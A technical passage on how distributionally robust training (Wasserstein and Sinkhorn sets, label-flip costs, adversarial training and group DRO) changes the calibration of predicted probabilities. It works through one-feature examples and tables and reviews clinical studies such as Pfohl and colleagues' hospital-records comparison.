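Suppose first that labels cannot flip, so $\kappa=\infty$, and that the model is a logistic regression with log-odds $b+w\cdot x$. Moving an input by one unit changes the log-odds by at most $\|w\|_*$, the dual norm of the weights. This norm is the ordinary length of $w$ if distance is Euclidean, or the sum of the absolute weights if distance is the largest change in any one feature.

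Log loss never rises faster than the log-odds fall, so at a price of $\|w\|_*$ or more no move pays for itself. At any lower price, the adversary could gain without limit by moving an example ever further to the wrong side. The best price is therefore exactly $\|w\|_*$, and robust training becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

This is ERM plus the radius times a norm of the weights, a form of regularised logistic regression that statisticians already used. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved this result for a model without an intercept $b$. The same argument works with an intercept, because moving an input does not change $b$, so the penalty does not include it.

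That matters for calibration. At the optimum the slope in $b$ is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(x)]=P(y=1).$$

The mean prediction on the training data equals the base rate, the overall share of positives, at every radius. By contrast, the KL ball that took A to 0.75 lowered the mean prediction on the reference population from 0.75 to 0.65. The equality fails if an implementation treats the intercept as the weight on a constant feature and penalises it with the other weights. On a population with a positive rate of 0.75 and no other features, the model would then predict $0.75-\varepsilon$.

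#### An example with one feature

Let $x$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, with positive rates of 0.9 and 0.1. By symmetry the intercept is zero. Let $f$ be the prediction at $+1$, so that the prediction at $-1$ is $1-f$. The slope of the average loss in $w$ is $f-0.9$ and the slope of the penalty is $\varepsilon$, so

$$f(+1)=0.9-\varepsilon,\qquad f(-1)=0.1+\varepsilon$$

for any radius below 0.4. At $\varepsilon=0.15$ the predictions are 0.75 and 0.25. From 0.4 on, the weight is zero and the model predicts 1/2 for everyone.

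When the radius $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4, the ECE equals $\varepsilon$, whereas for KL balls it grew with the square root of the radius. But $\varepsilon$ is in units of the input, so rescaling a feature changes how far robust training distorts the probabilities. If the same two groups were at $+10$ and $-10$, the predictions would shift by $\varepsilon/10$.

The reference population behaves differently because its base rate isn't 1/2. With A at $+1$ and B at $-1$, the two optimality conditions give predictions of $0.9-\varepsilon$ on A and $0.6+\varepsilon$ on B. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the model predicts 0.85 and 0.65, so it is underconfident on A and overconfident on B. None of the reweighting balls raised the prediction on B like this. At $\varepsilon=0.15$ the ECE drops from almost 0.15 to zero, and the model is calibrated again, but only because it predicts 0.75 for both A and B.

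The harm to calibration is also limited, because no move changes a label. Every distribution in the ball therefore has the same base rate as the training data, and a model that predicts 0.75 for everyone has an expected log loss of 0.562 on all of them. The robust model's worst-case loss, and therefore its loss on the training data, is at most 0.562. Since the refinement error is at least 0.499, the calibration error is at most 0.063 at any radius. By comparison, a KL ball large enough to force every prediction to 1/2 produces a loss of 0.693 on the same data.

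In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) note that, in regression, all distributions in such a ball share the same distribution of outcomes, and they criticize this assumption as counterintuitive. For calibration it seems to be an advantage, at least if the base rate is stable.

#### Shrinkage as a correction

On a finite sample, some shrinkage can bring predictions closer to the truth. If a small sample showed rates of 0.95 and 0.05 where the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1, a radius of 0.05 would correct the predictions exactly, but no one could know that from the sample alone.

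In one simulation with ten features, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues looked for the radius at which the worst-case loss was at least as high as the average test loss in 95% of runs. This radius was about 0.2 for 10 training examples, 0.02 for 100 and 0.003 for 1,000. Accuracy rose with the radius until the ball was roughly large enough for this guarantee, then fell. In a second simulation, with 100 examples and smaller true weights, the fitted weights were close to zero once the radius reached 0.1, and nearly every case had a log loss of 0.69, the loss from predicting 1/2.

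They also compared methods on real data, including a breast cancer dataset, over 100 random splits. On that dataset, the highest test losses for ordinary logistic regression averaged 20.3. A log loss of 20.3 means that the model gave the actual outcome a probability of under two in a billion. The norm penalty reduced the average to 1.3. They didn't measure calibration, but losses as high as 20.3 are hard to explain unless the unpenalised model was severely overconfident.

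### A worst case that the adversary only approaches

An unrestricted robust model is calibrated on its worst-case distribution when such a distribution exists. For logistic regression with log loss and an unbounded input space, there is no worst-case distribution, because the adversary can always raise the expected loss slightly by moving a smaller amount of mass farther.

In the one-feature example at $\varepsilon=0.15$, the weight is $\log 3\approx1.10$. The adversary moves some of the positive cases at $x=+1$ to the left and moves no other cases.

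| Share moved | Distance | Increase in expected loss | Positive rate left at x = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 2 | 0.082 | 0.882 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 0.151 | 0.898 |
| 0.001 | 150 | 0.163 | 0.900 |
| towards 0 | without limit | towards 0.165 | towards 0.9 |

In each row, share times distance equals the whole budget of 0.15. The gain keeps rising because log loss gets steeper as a case moves further to the wrong side, and its slope reaches its maximum only at infinity. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a general sequence of distributions of this kind, in which a shrinking part of one training example's mass moves ever further away.

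The model predicts 0.75 at $x=+1$, but on these nearly worst distributions about 90% of the cases there are positive, so it is no better calibrated on them than on the training data. If we fit an ordinary logistic regression to each distribution in the sequence, however, the fits still converge to the robust model. A few positive cases very far to the left act as outliers and flatten the fitted curve. The only calibration this argument guarantees is that the mean prediction of each fit matches the base rate.

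Limits on the inputs change this. Suppose $x$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$. To raise the loss, the adversary must move a case the full distance of 2. Moving a positive case from $+1$ to $-1$ increases its loss by $w$, so the gain per unit of distance is $w/2$ instead of $w$. The predictions become $0.9-\varepsilon/2$ and $0.1+\varepsilon/2$, or 0.825 and 0.175 at $\varepsilon=0.15$. A worst-case distribution now exists, and the model is calibrated on it. The adversary produces it by moving 3.75% of the population, all positive cases, from $+1$ to $-1$ and as many negative cases from $-1$ to $+1$. Pixel intensities and blood glucose levels also have natural limits, so the plain norm penalty probably guards against many inputs that could never occur.

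### Flipping labels clips the probabilities

Setting $\kappa$ to infinity assumes that every recorded label is correct. In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also interpreted it as a belief that the input determines the label. That looks too strong, because the adversary can still move a positive and a negative case to the same input at a finite cost. In their later paper, they say only that the labels are measured exactly. In both papers they prefer a finite $\kappa$, which they interpret as the user's trust in the labels.

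With a finite $\kappa$, robust logistic regression gains an extra term. Write the label as $\tilde y=\pm1$ and the log-odds as $s(x)$. Flipping a label raises the loss by exactly $\tilde y\,s(x)$, so the objective becomes

$$\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\max\{0,\ \tilde y\,s(x)-\lambda\kappa\}\bigr],\qquad \lambda\ge\|w\|_*.$$

The new term penalises confident correct predictions. It affects only examples more than $\kappa$ from the decision boundary, because the transport cost of flipping a nearer example's label outweighs the increase in loss. On all six real-data tasks, accuracy was 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points higher with $\kappa=1$ than with $\kappa=\infty$. On the breast cancer data, the average of the highest test losses fell from 1.3 to 0.9. A finite $\kappa$ also removes the guarantee on the mean prediction, because label flips change the base rate.

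The effect is clearest when the inputs stay fixed and the model is unrestricted. With radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary can then flip a share $\varepsilon/\kappa$ of all labels. It wants the distribution with the greatest entropy. At an input with positive rate $q$, flipping positives to negatives raises the entropy by

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

per unit of flipped mass, which is largest where $q$ is closest to 1. The adversary therefore starts with the most confident cases and brings them down until they are level with the next most confident. As under CVaR, this clips the predictions to the interval from $1-c$ to $c$, but here the cap $c$ solves

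$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\max\{p(x),1-p(x)\}-c)_+\bigr]=\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}.$$

On the reference population, flipping 7.5% of all labels lowers A by 15 percentage points, from 0.90 to 0.75, because A makes up half the cases. B stays at 0.60. The worst-case loss is 0.618, compared with 0.664 for ERM, but the log loss on the training data rises from 0.499 to 0.535.

The ECE is 0.075, the share of labels that the adversary flips. The two are equal for any population as long as the cap is above 1/2. Knowing what share of labels an adversary might flip is therefore enough to know the ideal robust model's ECE in advance, whereas knowing the radius of a KL or chi-squared ball is not. The cap still depends on who else is in the data. If the data contained only A, flipping the same 7.5% of labels would lower the prediction to 0.825. In the full population, A and B both get 0.60 when 15% of labels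 are flipped, and everyone gets 1/2 when 25% are.

A finite $\kappa$ is a questionable way to handle label noise, though, if the aim is accurate probabilities. Random label errors already move the observed rates towards 1/2, and the adversary's flips move them further in the same direction.

### Adversarial training moves every input a little

Adversarial training is a common defence against small, deliberate changes to images that make a network misclassify them. During training, an attack moves each input by up to a fixed distance to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network learns from the moved inputs. For a deep network, the attack only approximates the worst move.

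This corresponds to another Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$, in which the cost of a transport plan is its longest single move instead of the average, so the adversary can no longer send a small mass far away. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that the worst-case loss over a $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is at least the average loss when every example may move by up to $\varepsilon$, and at most the average loss when each may move very slightly further.

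In the one-feature example, this makes the distortion much smaller. For a logistic regression with labels fixed, the predictions at $x=+1$ are:

| Radius | Average distance limited ($W_1$) | Every distance limited ($W_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.850 | 0.899 |
| 0.15 | 0.750 | 0.896 |
| 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.885 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.836 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A first-order approximation that Chu describes helps to explain the difference. For a small $\varepsilon$, the $W_\infty$ adversary raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the average slope of the loss in the input, which for logistic regression is

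$$|w|\;\mathbb{E}_P|y-f(x)|.$$

Under ERM the second factor is only 0.18, because the model classifies most cases correctly with a small error. Shrinking the weight makes these errors larger. If the weight halves, the prediction falls to 0.75 and the average error rises to 0.30. The product then falls by just 17%, so making the model less confident gives little protection.

The model is still poorly calibrated on the attacked inputs. At $\varepsilon=0.15$, positive cases at $+1$ move to 0.85 and negative cases there move to 1.15. At 1.15 the model predicts 0.92, but every case there is negative. No logistic regression would fit these attacked data better. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise observes that adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss without explicitly enforcing calibration under perturbation.

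An unrestricted model would do better. If A and B are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, it can predict 0.9 at every point within $\varepsilon$ of A and 0.6 at every point within $\varepsilon$ of B. The adversary then cannot raise the loss by moving inputs, and the model loses no refinement. If A and B are closer than that, the adversary can move all the cases to the same point, and the model loses refinement because it predicts 0.75 for both. The model is calibrated on the training data in both cases. So for two well-defined kinds of input, the theory predicts at most a loss of refinement, and any miscalibration in a real adversarially trained network must come from a richer mix of inputs, the limits of the network or the training itself.

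### Measured calibration of adversarially trained networks

The most recent evidence comes from a method closely related to adversarial training. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trains image classifiers with a cap on the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's outputs can change per unit of change in the input. In logistic regression that constant is $\|w\|_*$, so the cap and the norm penalty limit the same quantity. In the one-feature example, capping the weight at 1.10 gives the same 0.75 as a penalty with $\varepsilon=0.15$.

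They trained networks with different caps and measured the ECE of each. Networks with low caps were underconfident, those with high caps were overconfident, and ECE was lowest at a cap of about 32. According to them, a network with a low cap is underconfident because it cannot change its prediction quickly enough where two classes lie close together, so it spreads probability over both. For the network with a cap of 1, multiplying the outputs by about 1.85 after training gave the best calibration. They attribute the large gap between 1.85 and 32 mainly to accuracy, since the tightly capped network makes many more mistakes and should therefore be less confident anyway.

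After each pass through the training data, their method finds the temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divides the cap by it. This repeats until the temperature settles at 1. Rescaling the outputs after training would not change which attacks the network provably withstands, because the gap between the top two classes and the Lipschitz constant would change by the same factor. The cap therefore seems to affect calibration largely through the scale of the outputs, although it also changes what the network learns.

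*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) also addresses underconfidence. Ordinary adversarial examples expose cases where a network is too confident, and the paper proposes also training on "inverse" examples, which target cases where the network is not confident enough.

The largest comparison for adversarial training itself is *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025). It evaluated 326 publicly available models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared adversarially trained models with standard versions of the same architectures. Its calibration measure combines ECE with a variant that uses adaptive bins. The paper reports a trend towards higher calibration error under adversarial training, but its stated conclusion omits calibration and lists better robustness and significantly worse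 accuracy and class balance.

Grabinski and colleagues (2022) had earlier found evidence of the opposite for ResNets, a family of image networks, as Hesse and colleagues point out. Both results can be right, because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If adversarial training mostly lowers confidence, it will help networks that start out very overconfident and harm those that start out close to calibrated. The U-shaped curve that Chiron and colleagues found fits this explanation, but comparing signed errors before and after adversarial training would test it better. The training recipes of public models also differ in more than the attack used, so even the matched comparison does not isolate the attack's effect.

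### Entropic smoothing gives a gradual cap

Sinkhorn sets are a smoothed version of Wasserstein balls. They replace the transport cost with

$$\inf_\gamma\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(z,z')]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma,P\otimes\nu)\Bigr\},$$

where $\gamma$ is a transport plan from $P$ to $Q$, $\nu$ is a fixed reference distribution over destinations and $\eta$ sets the amount of smoothing. The added term charges the adversary for sending all of an example's mass to one place. By the same Donsker–Varadhan inequality that gave the KL dual, the supremum inside the Wasserstein dual becomes

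$$\lambda\eta\,\log\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\nu}\Bigl[\exp\frac{\ell(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')}{\lambda\eta}\Bigr],$$

which approaches the original supremum as $\eta$ shrinks, if $\nu$ covers all the possible destinations.

Each example's mass now spreads over many destinations, with more going where the loss is high and the distance short. If $\nu$ is a normal distribution over the inputs, its tails are thin enough that nothing is gained by sending a tiny mass to infinity, so a worst-case distribution exists and an unrestricted model is calibrated on it. However, that distribution is a blurred version of the data. Leaving every example where it is has an infinite transport cost when $\nu$ is continuous, so the training distribution is not in the set. Where inputs with different positive rates lie close together, the blur mixes them and pulls their predictions towards each other, even at the smallest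 usable radius.

For label flips with fixed inputs, smoothing turns the hard cap into a gradual one. If $\nu$ gives both labels equal probability, the adversary flips a positive label at an input with predicted log-odds $s$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl((\lambda\kappa-s)/(\lambda\eta)\bigr)}.$$

Without smoothing, a threshold of $\lambda\kappa=\log3$ caps confidence at 0.75, so the predictions for true rates of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.75. With smoothing of $\lambda\eta=0.25$ and the same threshold, they are 0.577, 0.690 and 0.705. The two highest predictions now differ slightly, but the prediction for the true rate of 0.6 is no longer correct.

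## Mixtures of known groups: one prediction for populations with different rates

A divergence ball can include shifts nobody has reason to expect, such as label flips among only the most confident cases. A user who knows which populations a model will serve can build the uncertainty set from those populations instead. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) split the training data into known groups and guard against every mixture of them. They call this group DRO and credit earlier versions to Hu and colleagues and to Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*.

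Write $L_g(f)$ for the model's expected loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ for the weight that the adversary gives the group. Group DRO solves

$$\min_f\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(f)\;=\;\min_f\ \max_g\ L_g(f),$$

where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. The set has no radius, and it does not depend on how common each group is in the training data.

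### How the weights change during training

Training starts with equal group weights and then repeats the following steps, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists in full. The algorithm picks a group at random, draws a training example from it and computes the loss $\ell$. It multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Then it takes a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by the group's new weight. Groups with high losses gain weight, so the model learns more from them. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found this approach unstable in some settings.

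A KL ball also produces exponential weights, but for individual examples. In group DRO, all examples in a group share one weight, so the adversary cannot give a group's negatives more weight than its positives. It can change the rates the model learns only by changing the mix of groups.

### One prediction for two rates

Under the conditions of the minimax theorem, the model again reports the conditional probabilities of the highest-entropy distribution in the set. If $p_g(x)$ is the density of inputs in group $g$, and $q$ now stands for the weights of that highest-entropy mixture, then

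$$f^*(x)=\frac{\sum_g q_g\,p_g(x)\,P_g(y=1\mid x)}{\sum_g q_g\,p_g(x)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the groups' positive rates at $x$. If all the groups have the same rate at each input, the average equals that rate for any weights, so the true conditional probabilities remain optimal.

The result changes when the rates differ and the model cannot see the group. Suppose the inputs are uninformative, 90% of cases come from a group with a positive rate of 0.2, and 10% come from a group with a rate of 0.6. ERM predicts the pooled rate, 0.24. Group DRO predicts 0.50, which minimizes the larger of the two groups' log losses. Below 0.50 the second group has the higher loss, and raising the prediction reduces it, while above 0.50 the first group has the higher loss, and raising the prediction increases it. The worst-case distribution puts 75% of its weight on the second group, which gives it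 a positive rate of 0.50.

Group DRO's prediction of 0.50 is not calibrated for either group or for the pooled data, where its ECE is 0.26 and its log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.551 for ERM. The entire difference of 0.142 is calibration error, so the entropy bound of Verma and colleagues is exact here. No single prediction could match the rates of both groups, but ERM's matches the overall rate in the population that supplied the data. Group DRO would predict 0.50 whether the second group made up 1% of cases or half of them.

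With two groups and no inputs, group DRO predicts 1/2 whenever the rates lie on opposite sides of 1/2. If both rates lie on the same side, it predicts the one closer to 1/2. For a rare outcome, it therefore predicts the higher-risk group's rate for everyone.

#### Groups that include the label

Sagawa and colleagues often define groups by both the label and another attribute. In their version of the CelebA task, the four groups are blond women, dark-haired women, blond men and dark-haired men. The adversary can then change the share of blond people among the men, which it couldn't do if the groups were only men and women.

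If the photograph reveals the person's sex, the formula for $f^*$ reduces to Bayes' rule with new base rates. For each sex $a$, with $P_{a1}$ and $P_{a0}$ the training shares of blond and dark-haired people of that sex and $q_{a1}$ and $q_{a0}$ the adversary's weights, the predicted log-odds are the true log-odds plus the constant

$$\log\frac{q_{a1}}{q_{a0}}-\log\frac{P_{a1}}{P_{a0}}.$$

Suppose 2% of the photographs of men show blond hair and the adversary gives blond and dark-haired men equal weight. The model multiplies the odds of blond hair for every man by 49. A blurred photograph with a true probability of 2% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true probability of 20% gets 92%. This set adds a constant to the log-odds for each sex, whereas a KL ball divides all log-odds by one constant. Subtracting the right constant for each sex after training would therefore undo the change,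 but dividing by a temperature would not.

### Measuring each group against its own best loss

In the two-group example, no prediction can bring the second group's log loss below 0.673, the entropy of a 0.6 rate, while the first group's loss can fall to 0.500. Group DRO compares raw losses, so the adversary puts most of its weight on the second group partly because that group is harder to predict.

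In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose minimising the worst-case regret instead. A model's regret on a distribution is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any available model could achieve there. One of their examples is estimating the mean of two distributions under squared error. The first distribution always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

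| Estimate | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin flip | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO gives a prediction of 0.6 because this lowers the loss on the coin flip by 0.03, even though it raises the loss on the constant by 0.21. Noise that no estimate could remove accounts for 0.25 of the coin flip's loss. Minimising regret gives a prediction of 0.3.

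For an unrestricted model, the reason is visible in what the adversary maximises. When the loss was the objective, it maximised the entropy of the mixture. With regret, it maximises

$$H\Bigl(\sum_g q_gP_g\Bigr)-\sum_g q_g H(P_g),$$

so the noise within each group cancels, and the adversary gains only where the groups' rates disagree. On the two-group example, this gives a prediction of about 0.39.

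| Objective | Prediction | Weight on second group | Loss on first, second | Regret on first, second | ECE on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.24 | 10% | 0.505, 0.966 | 0.005, 0.293 | 0 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.39 | 48% | 0.587, 0.759 | 0.086, 0.086 | 0.15 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 75% | 0.693, 0.693 | 0.193, 0.020 | 0.26 |

Minimising regret reduces the pooled ECE but does not restore calibration. A much simpler method, ERM on equal numbers of cases from each group, predicts 0.40 here, which is almost the same result.

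Regret can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe two distributions and three models, one of which fits the first distribution perfectly but does badly on the second. Compared with that perfect fit, the other two models both have a regret of about 0.5 on the first distribution. Minimax regret picks whichever of the two is very slightly better there, even though its loss on the second distribution is 0.9 and the other's is 0.4. Agarwal and Zhang consider DRO's choice arguably the right one in this case.

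#### Estimating the baseline

Oren and colleagues had already used a baseline of this kind for language models trained on a mixture of topics. For each text, they subtract the log loss of the best possible model for its topic from the trained model's log loss. The average difference over a topic's texts is the KL divergence between the topic's true distribution and the model's. In practice, they have to estimate the best possible loss because it is unknown.

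Errors in that estimate affect the predictions directly. If we add a constant $c_g$ to each group's loss in the two-group example, the robust prediction satisfies

$$\log\frac{f}{1-f}=\frac{c_2-c_1}{0.6-0.2},$$

as long as the result lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Otherwise the prediction stops at the nearer of the two rates. Setting both constants to zero gives group DRO, and setting each to minus the group's entropy gives minimax regret. Underestimating the second group's best loss by 0.05 raises the regret prediction from 0.39 to 0.42. Sagawa and colleagues add constants for a different purpose. They expect a small group to do worse on new data than on training data, so they add an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size. If this gave the second group 0.1 more than the first, the prediction would rise to 0.56.

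*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) calls such constants "calibration terms", in a sense unrelated to calibrated probabilities. It warns that they are hard to set correctly and that the right values depend on the application.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful procedure. Its groups are patients who had different combinations of medical tests. Even if two groups come from the same population, the one with more tests has a best loss that is at least as low, so raw losses don't reliably show which group's predictions are furthest from the best possible. The procedure estimates each group's best loss by cross-validation, using a second round within each fold to choose the type of model. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error, because an estimate that is too high would hide some of the group's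 excess loss. The margin is larger for small groups, which moves the predictions towards those groups' rates. On three medical datasets, the full method, which also aligns how the network represents the different groups, lowered the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods. This reduction could come from better calibration, better refinement or both.

### Group DRO on hospital records

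The most detailed calibration results for group DRO come from Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, a preprint later published in *Scientific Reports* in February 2022. They used the records of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. For 21,139 intensive care patients in the MIMIC-III database and 30,680 in the eICU database, they predicted death in hospital using the first 48 hours of data. They defined groups by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

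The baseline was ERM on all the data. The alternatives were separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing the ERM model with the best worst-group performance, and five kinds of group DRO. One kind of group DRO used the plain loss, and two added constants that depended on group size. A fourth gave a group more weight when the model ranked its patients poorly, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

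The fifth, called the marginal-baselined loss, subtracts the entropy of the group's overall outcome rate. With no inputs, this equals regret. With informative inputs, it subtracts too much, because a good model can achieve a lower loss than predicting the overall rate. The excess is largest for the groups whose inputs are most informative, so the adversary gives those groups too little weight.

They measured calibration by using logistic regression on the test data to fit a smooth curve that predicts the outcome from the model's output. The absolute calibration error is the average gap between this curve and the model's predictions. It resembles ECE without bins, but it misses any error the fitted curve cannot represent.

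For deaths at Stanford, ERM had an absolute calibration error of 0.0027, with a 95% interval from 0.0012 to 0.0035. The error was 0.0065 for Black patients, 0.0063 for patients under 30, and 0.0068 for those aged 75 to 90. Death rates were also low. Among patients under 30 the rate was 0.0069, so the average error was almost as large as the risk.

Pfohl and colleagues report these improvements over ERM in groups' calibration for that outcome:

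| Method | Group | Change in absolute calibration error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Black patients | −0.0035 | −0.0089 to −0.00048 |
| Separate models | Ages 18 to 30 | −0.0030 | −0.0052 to −0.00058 |
| Separate models | Ages 30 to 45 | −0.0027 | −0.0044 to −0.0016 |
| Group DRO by age | Ages 75 to 90 | −0.0037 | −0.0057 to −0.00045 |

With this many groups, methods and measures, a few intervals would exclude zero by chance. Group DRO by age also increased the calibration error and the loss for other groups, especially younger ones. The AUC version increased them the most and the marginal-baselined version the least.

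This pattern is roughly what the theory predicts. The death rate ranged from 0.6% at ages 30 to 45 to 4.1% at ages 75 to 90. A model with no inputs would predict 2.1% for everyone under ERM and 4.1% under group DRO, nearly seven times the rate at ages 30 to 45. Minimax regret would give 2.1%, which happens to match ERM. The real models had age, sex, race and ethnicity among their inputs, so they could give patients different predictions. But the oldest patients had the highest loss, and group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, so more accurate predictions for a group well below that maximum do little to improve its objective.

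Other methods seldom beat ERM on the other tasks. Separate models and some versions of DRO improved overall calibration when predicting long stays, but they didn't lower the loss. No method improved on ERM for readmission, and ERM did best for deaths in intensive care. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group probably requires more data from it, or inputs that make its outcomes less noisy.

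Their design may have favoured ERM slightly, because they trained the DRO models with the network size and learning rate that worked best for ERM. They also caution that they mostly studied large networks on large datasets, and that robust methods might help more with smaller models or more extreme imbalance.

### Later clinical and fairness studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly support these conclusions, though their main results are about accuracy or loss rather than calibration. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) finds that group DRO and resampling improve fairness with some choices of groups, but with other choices they lower the worst group's accuracy and widen the gap between groups.

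*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to trained classifiers. On one version of an artificial image task, retraining raised accuracy on minority cases from nearly zero to about half, but lowered it on the majority groups. The classifier also became less confident. This is consistent with a pull towards 1/2, but without observed frequencies we cannot tell whether calibration improved or worsened.

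Some newer methods beat ERM on clinical data. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) correct a trained classifier along the directions in which its errors concentrate, without using group labels. Compared with ERM, this raised the worst group's accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive care database, and by 0.9 on a registry of heart patients. Several other robust methods did worse than ERM on the registry. Konti and colleagues did use a form of group DRO, and their result is probably the strongest evidence against Pfohl and colleagues' conclusion. But their groups had different inputs as well as different patients, which gives a baselined method more to correct.

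### Giving the model the group label

If the model can see the group in the two-group example, it can predict 0.2 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. These predictions are calibrated within each group and on every mixture. ERM finds them with enough data, and so does minimax regret, because any other predictions leave at least one group with positive regret. Group DRO on the raw loss may still not find them. It leaves the prediction for the first group, which is easier, undetermined between about 0.04 and 0.48, as with A when the adversary could only change the mix of A and B.

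A predictor can be much less accurate without the group label. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) simulated a majority and a minority. A linear classifier could classify either group perfectly, but not both together, so a classifier that knew the group could have got every case right. ERM classified 89% of the majority and 54% of the minority correctly. Robust training with an f-divergence set instead of known groups classified 69% of the majority and 67% of the minority correctly. This nearly closed the gap but lowered overall accuracy from 83% to 68%.

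Clinical data also offer some support for adapting models to groups. In *Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning*, adapting an acute kidney injury prediction model to each of 20 high-risk subgroups raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.65. AUC measures ranking, so we can infer little about calibration from this improvement.

The law may forbid using the group label as an input. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the results of employment tests on those grounds. A lender or employer who included these labels in a scoring model's inputs would run a legal risk. Group DRO needs the labels only during training, which may reduce the risk, but applicants with the same features then get the same score even if their groups have different rates.

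Gourabathina and colleagues note that group labels can be expensive, noisy or missing, and that the groups that matter can change, as they did with new variants and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. They add that optimising for the known groups gives no direct control over results for unlabelled groups. Konti and colleagues observe that hospitals using a separate model for each group have more models to monitor and maintain.

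Small groups are a problem even with perfect group labels. The Stanford data included 8,189 Black patients, about 163 of whom died in hospital. With a quarter of the data set aside for testing, only about 40 of those deaths would be available to check a model's calibration for that group. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* instead corrects the predictions after training, for many overlapping groups, but this also requires group labels and enough cases in each group.

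## Sets that keep conditional probabilities or chosen averages fixed

Group DRO leaves the true conditional probabilities optimal when all the groups share them. In an input-only set, all distributions share them by definition. The adversary may change how common each kind of input is, but not the label probabilities at any input, so every distribution in the set has the form $Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)$. A looser constraint fixes certain averages, such as the share of positives in each group, and protects calibration only to the extent that those averages describe the labels.

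### Only the inputs may change

Reporting $P(y=1\mid x)$ minimises a proper loss at every input separately, as in ordinary training. It therefore gives the lowest possible expected loss on every distribution in an input-only set, including the worst one. Farnia and Tse (2016) note in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* that the best decision rule depends only on the label probabilities given the input, and stays best when the distribution of inputs changes.

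On the reference population, the predictions 0.9 and 0.6 are therefore robust at any radius. If the adversary can multiply the weight of any input by at most $1/0.7$, it raises B's share of cases from 50% to 71%, and the worst-case loss is 0.574. Under CVaR at the same level, where the adversary could weight positives and negatives differently, the prediction on A fell to 0.75.

The solution may not be unique, though, because the prediction on A is largely undetermined once the adversary can discard A. To do that, the adversary must be able to double weights, or have a KL radius on the inputs of at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. Choosing the robust solution with the lowest average loss on the training data restores the prediction of 0.9 on A.

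A restricted model can still be miscalibrated. For example, a model that cannot tell A from B has to give both the same prediction. ERM predicts 0.75, which is calibrated on the training data. When the adversary raises B's share to 71%, the best single prediction is 0.686, which has an ECE of 0.064 on the training data.

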